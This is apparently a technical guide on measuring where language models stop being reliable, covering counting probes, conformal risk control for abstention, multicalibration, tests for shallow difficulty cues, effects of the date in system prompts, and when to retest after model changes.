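A search spends most of its trials where accuracy is changing. Dai and Fan introduced *Stable Counting Capacity* in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026). They asked models to count the identical symbols, such as "a", in a list. The search starts with 16 lists of around 32 items. If the average error is below 5% of the length, it moves to longer lists. Otherwise, it repeatedly narrows the gap between the longest length the model passed and the shortest it failed. This is quick, but a model could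 pass at 100 items even if every count were off by four.

The revised paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), requires exact answers. It tests each length once, starting from one item, and finds the cutoff that best separates a range where the model is mostly right from one where it is mostly wrong. Testing stops when accuracy beyond the cutoff is clearly below half. The 205 models lost count at a median of 50 items, and the best reached 627.

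The first error would have been a poor estimate of this boundary, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model still counted at least one longer list correctly. The first error also depends on how many lengths the researcher tests. When only every fifth length was tested, the first error came 12 items later on average, while the fitted boundary typically moved by two items.

The boundary that Dai and Fan measure comes too late for deciding when to warn a user, because by then the model is already wrong close to half the time. They deliberately ignore a drop from perfect accuracy to 95%, even though such a drop could be reason enough to use a calculator. Their method also assumes a single boundary, so it could misjudge a model like GPT-5, whose accuracy on long sums rises and falls as the number of digits grows.

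A developer can combine the three approaches by testing small inputs exhaustively, searching for the lengths where accuracy starts to fall, and then drawing a few hundred random problems at each of those lengths. When computing an overall average, the developer should weight the results at each length by that length's share of real use, because this testing oversamples hard lengths.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

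*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a reliable margin around its next answer. Suppose a model estimates the number of days between two dates, and the developer checks 19 of its estimates. The developer sorts the errors by size, finds that the 18th smallest is 4 days, and adds "give or take 4 days" to each new estimate. If the next question comes from the same source as the first 19, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked by size, so it has at least an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being within the margin.

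As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this requires no assumptions about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. It does require the old and new questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Researchers call the 90% "coverage", which here means the chance that the range contains the right answer, not the share of inputs that the model answers.

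A margin is little use to someone who needs an exact sum, but a related method, *conformal risk control*, can set a confidence cutoff for abstention. Suppose k of n test problems would get a wrong answer at a given cutoff. The developer picks the lowest cutoff for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

On average, at most a share α of new inputs will then get a wrong answer. With 999 test problems and an α of 2%, the cutoff may let through wrong answers on up to 19 of them.

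This limit applies to errors as a share of all inputs, including those on which the model abstains. A model that answers only 4% of its inputs and gets half of those wrong still meets a 2% limit. The developer should therefore check the error rate among answered inputs separately.

The guarantee also depends on the answer key. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that turn questions into database queries, with a limit of 10%. Standard tests in this field accept a query if it returns the expected result from one example database, which a wrong query can do by chance. When two experts judged the answers of two models, they found that one had answered 20.0% of the questions wrongly and the other 17.2%. Arithmetic is safer here because a computer can calculate the exact answer, but a mistake in the answer key for dates or units would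 weaken the guarantee in the same way.

### How an average guarantee fails on long inputs

Suppose 90% of the sums used to set the cutoff are short and 10% are long. At the chosen cutoff, the model gives a wrong answer to 0.5% of the short sums and 12% of the long ones. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.65%, which is within the 2% limit. But a user who adds only long numbers gets a wrong answer 12% of the time. If long sums later make up half of all inputs, the overall rate rises to 6.25%, although the model hasn't changed.

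Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found this problem in tests of three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of questions changed, a single cutoff broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate cutoffs for groups of questions, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on the easier benchmark, though by the 3/n rule the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Without grouping by difficulty, the violation rate rose to 11%.

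But the method also reduced the share of questions the two models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, it either made models abstain on every question or failed to keep them within the limit.

Using ever smaller groups can't completely solve the problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible without further assumptions. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a compromise by giving guarantees for groups that the developer names in advance. For other groups, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides software to measure how far the results differ from the average.

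A developer who has results for each slice can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of inputs changes, as in the example. For inputs that don't divide as clearly as they do by number length, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to test questions that resemble the new ones.

In general, the error rate can't rise by more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new mixes, which is 0.4 when the share of long sums goes from 10% to 50%. In the example, the limit on the error rate would therefore rise from 2% to 42%, far above the actual rate of 6.25%. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to a model calibrated on school maths, also found that results on other subjects were much better than the worst case.

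### What multicalibration guarantees

*Multicalibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, at each level of confidence. The groups may overlap, as long sums and sums with many carries do. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, proves this is achievable for any list of sufficiently large groups.

Suppose a model answers 50 short sums and 50 long ones, stating 80% confidence each time. It gets 48 of the short sums and 32 of the long ones right, so it looks calibrated overall, with 80 correct answers out of 100. Multicalibration would change the stated confidence to 96% for the short sums and 64% for the long ones. A program then looks for the next mismatch, perhaps among sums with many carries, and repeats the correction until confidence is close to accuracy for every group on the list.

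In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found a similar mismatch in real data, even after correcting the confidence scores for a model's answers by topic. For computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. Adding groups based on the reasoning to the correction reduced the squared error of the scores by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions.

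The guarantee is weak for rare groups and doesn't cover groups that aren't on the list. In Fedorova and colleagues' definition, the allowed squared error is a fixed number divided by the group's share of the data. If that number is 0.001, a group that makes up half of the data can be off by about 4 percentage points, and one that makes up 1% can be off by about 32. Intervals that cross the end of February 2100 would be rare in a random set of dates, which is another reason to test them separately.

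### Has the model only learned what hard problems look like?

A model may pass all these tests by following a simple rule, such as abstaining when a number has more than 25 digits. The developer can check for such a rule by testing the model on problems where the rule would give the wrong signal.

| Check | Example | Result that suggests a shallow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out range | Train on sums of 1–20 and 31–40 digits, test on 21–30 and 41–60 | Confidence is accurate only at the lengths used in training |
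| Long but easy | Add 1 to a 40-digit number that doesn't end in 9 | The model abstains although it would be right |
| Short but hard | 127 × 82 for GPT-5.2, or the day after 28 February 2100 | The model is sure of a wrong answer |
| New format | Replace "4 hours" with "240 minutes" | Accuracy changes but confidence doesn't, or the reverse |

Problems that are long but easy, or short but hard, reveal whether a model signals its limits based on length rather than difficulty. Testing on lengths that weren't in the training data isn't enough, because a rule based on length can work just as well there.

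The developer has to measure which problems are easy for the model. Even powers of ten can be hard when written out in full, because 10^60 has 60 zeros, and the counting limit was 50 identical items or fewer in half of Dai and Fan's measurements. Writing powers of ten with an exponent avoids this difficulty.

Changing the format of a task can reveal failures even when average accuracy is high. The five models in Atta-Duncan's study got between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems right in their original form. But when the format varied, for example with a fraction instead of a decimal, they got every version of a problem right only 84.8% to 98.1% of the time. In the counting test, Claude Sonnet 5 could count the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs (§).

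A fault in the set-up can also look like the model's limit. In one experiment with a cap of 128 tokens per reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting until it ran out of space, which put its apparent limit between 39 and 65. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the apparent limit was between 320 and 424. Dai and Fan also found a service that reported success when it had returned an error. A program that didn't check for this would record an empty reply, which shouldn't be counted as an abstention.

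### The date in the system prompt

Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes the user's message, so running the same test on two days can give the model two different prompts. In November 2026, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026, using 96 questions from each of four benchmarks on general knowledge, school maths, following instructions and programming.

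With everything else fixed, changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed together. Accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. When the date stayed the same, the models' replies were identical, character for character.

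No date in this period made any model significantly less accurate than it was with the baseline date. The researchers also searched for dates that disrupted the models, and these had much larger effects. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on general knowledge with a date in the year 3846, and the Llama models often refused to answer because such dates seemed wrong. These results are a stress test, since a real system is unlikely to send that date unless its clock is badly wrong.

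The ordinary switches matter more for training and testing a model's signals. Near the competence boundary, a problem may be labelled "solved without a tool" one day and "needs a tool" the next. Labels based on one attempt are therefore unreliable, even when the software always picks the most probable token. Zahran and colleagues didn't measure confidence or abstention, so we don't know whether those signals change along with the answers.

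They examined eleven evaluation programs, none of which fixes the date by default. They recommend fixing it, saving it and reporting it with the results. Because people will use the model on many days, the developer should also repeat part of the test with several dates. For questions such as "How many days is it until Christmas?", the answer key has to use the same date as the prompt.

### When to test again

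| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything, with newly generated problems |
| Compressed model, new prompt or different sampling settings | Accuracy near the boundary, confidence and abstention cutoffs |
| Larger or smaller reasoning budget | The boundary for each operation, and whether abstention moves with it |
| New or updated tool | When the model calls it, what it writes, how it uses the result, and what it does if the tool fails |
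| Different users or types of question | The overall rates, and any slices not tested before |
| New clock rules | The answer key, then the affected dates |

A small technical change can invalidate a cutoff. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) gave eight small models multiple-choice questions and used conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated and ran the models with the same settings, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. They then kept the same models and questions but calibrated with a different *quantization* (how coarsely the software rounds a model's internal numbers to save memory) or *temperature* (how strongly its probabilities favour the top option) from the one used to run the models. The average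 fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

The method uses the model's probabilities, which temperature changes directly. Confidence that the model states in words might be less sensitive to temperature, but the developer would have to check. The effect also varied between models and benchmarks, and some mismatches did little harm, so a fixed correction wouldn't work.

The effect of changing the reasoning budget is just as hard to predict. Across 77 models Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero. But among six open models they studied more closely, the change ranged from a 40% drop to a 113% gain. Written reasoning usually helps much more with arithmetic, so a developer who shortens it to save money should expect the boundary of the model's competence to move.

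Between full tests, a developer can run the same small set of problems every day. If a model normally gets 90% of 200 problems right, it should make roughly 12 to 28 errors on most days, and about 40 if its accuracy has fallen to 80%. Problems near the boundary of the model's competence are the most sensitive to this kind of change. A few answers may switch just because the date in the prompt has changed, so the total number of errors is a more reliable sign of a drop in accuracy than any single error.

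Daily checks are especially useful for models that run on another company's servers, because the model can change without notice. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered models under several names. Eight "Claude" models stopped counting correctly at 460 to 480 items and gave nearly identical answers, although the real models' limits range from 92 to 622. The reseller later confirmed that all eight names referred to a single model.
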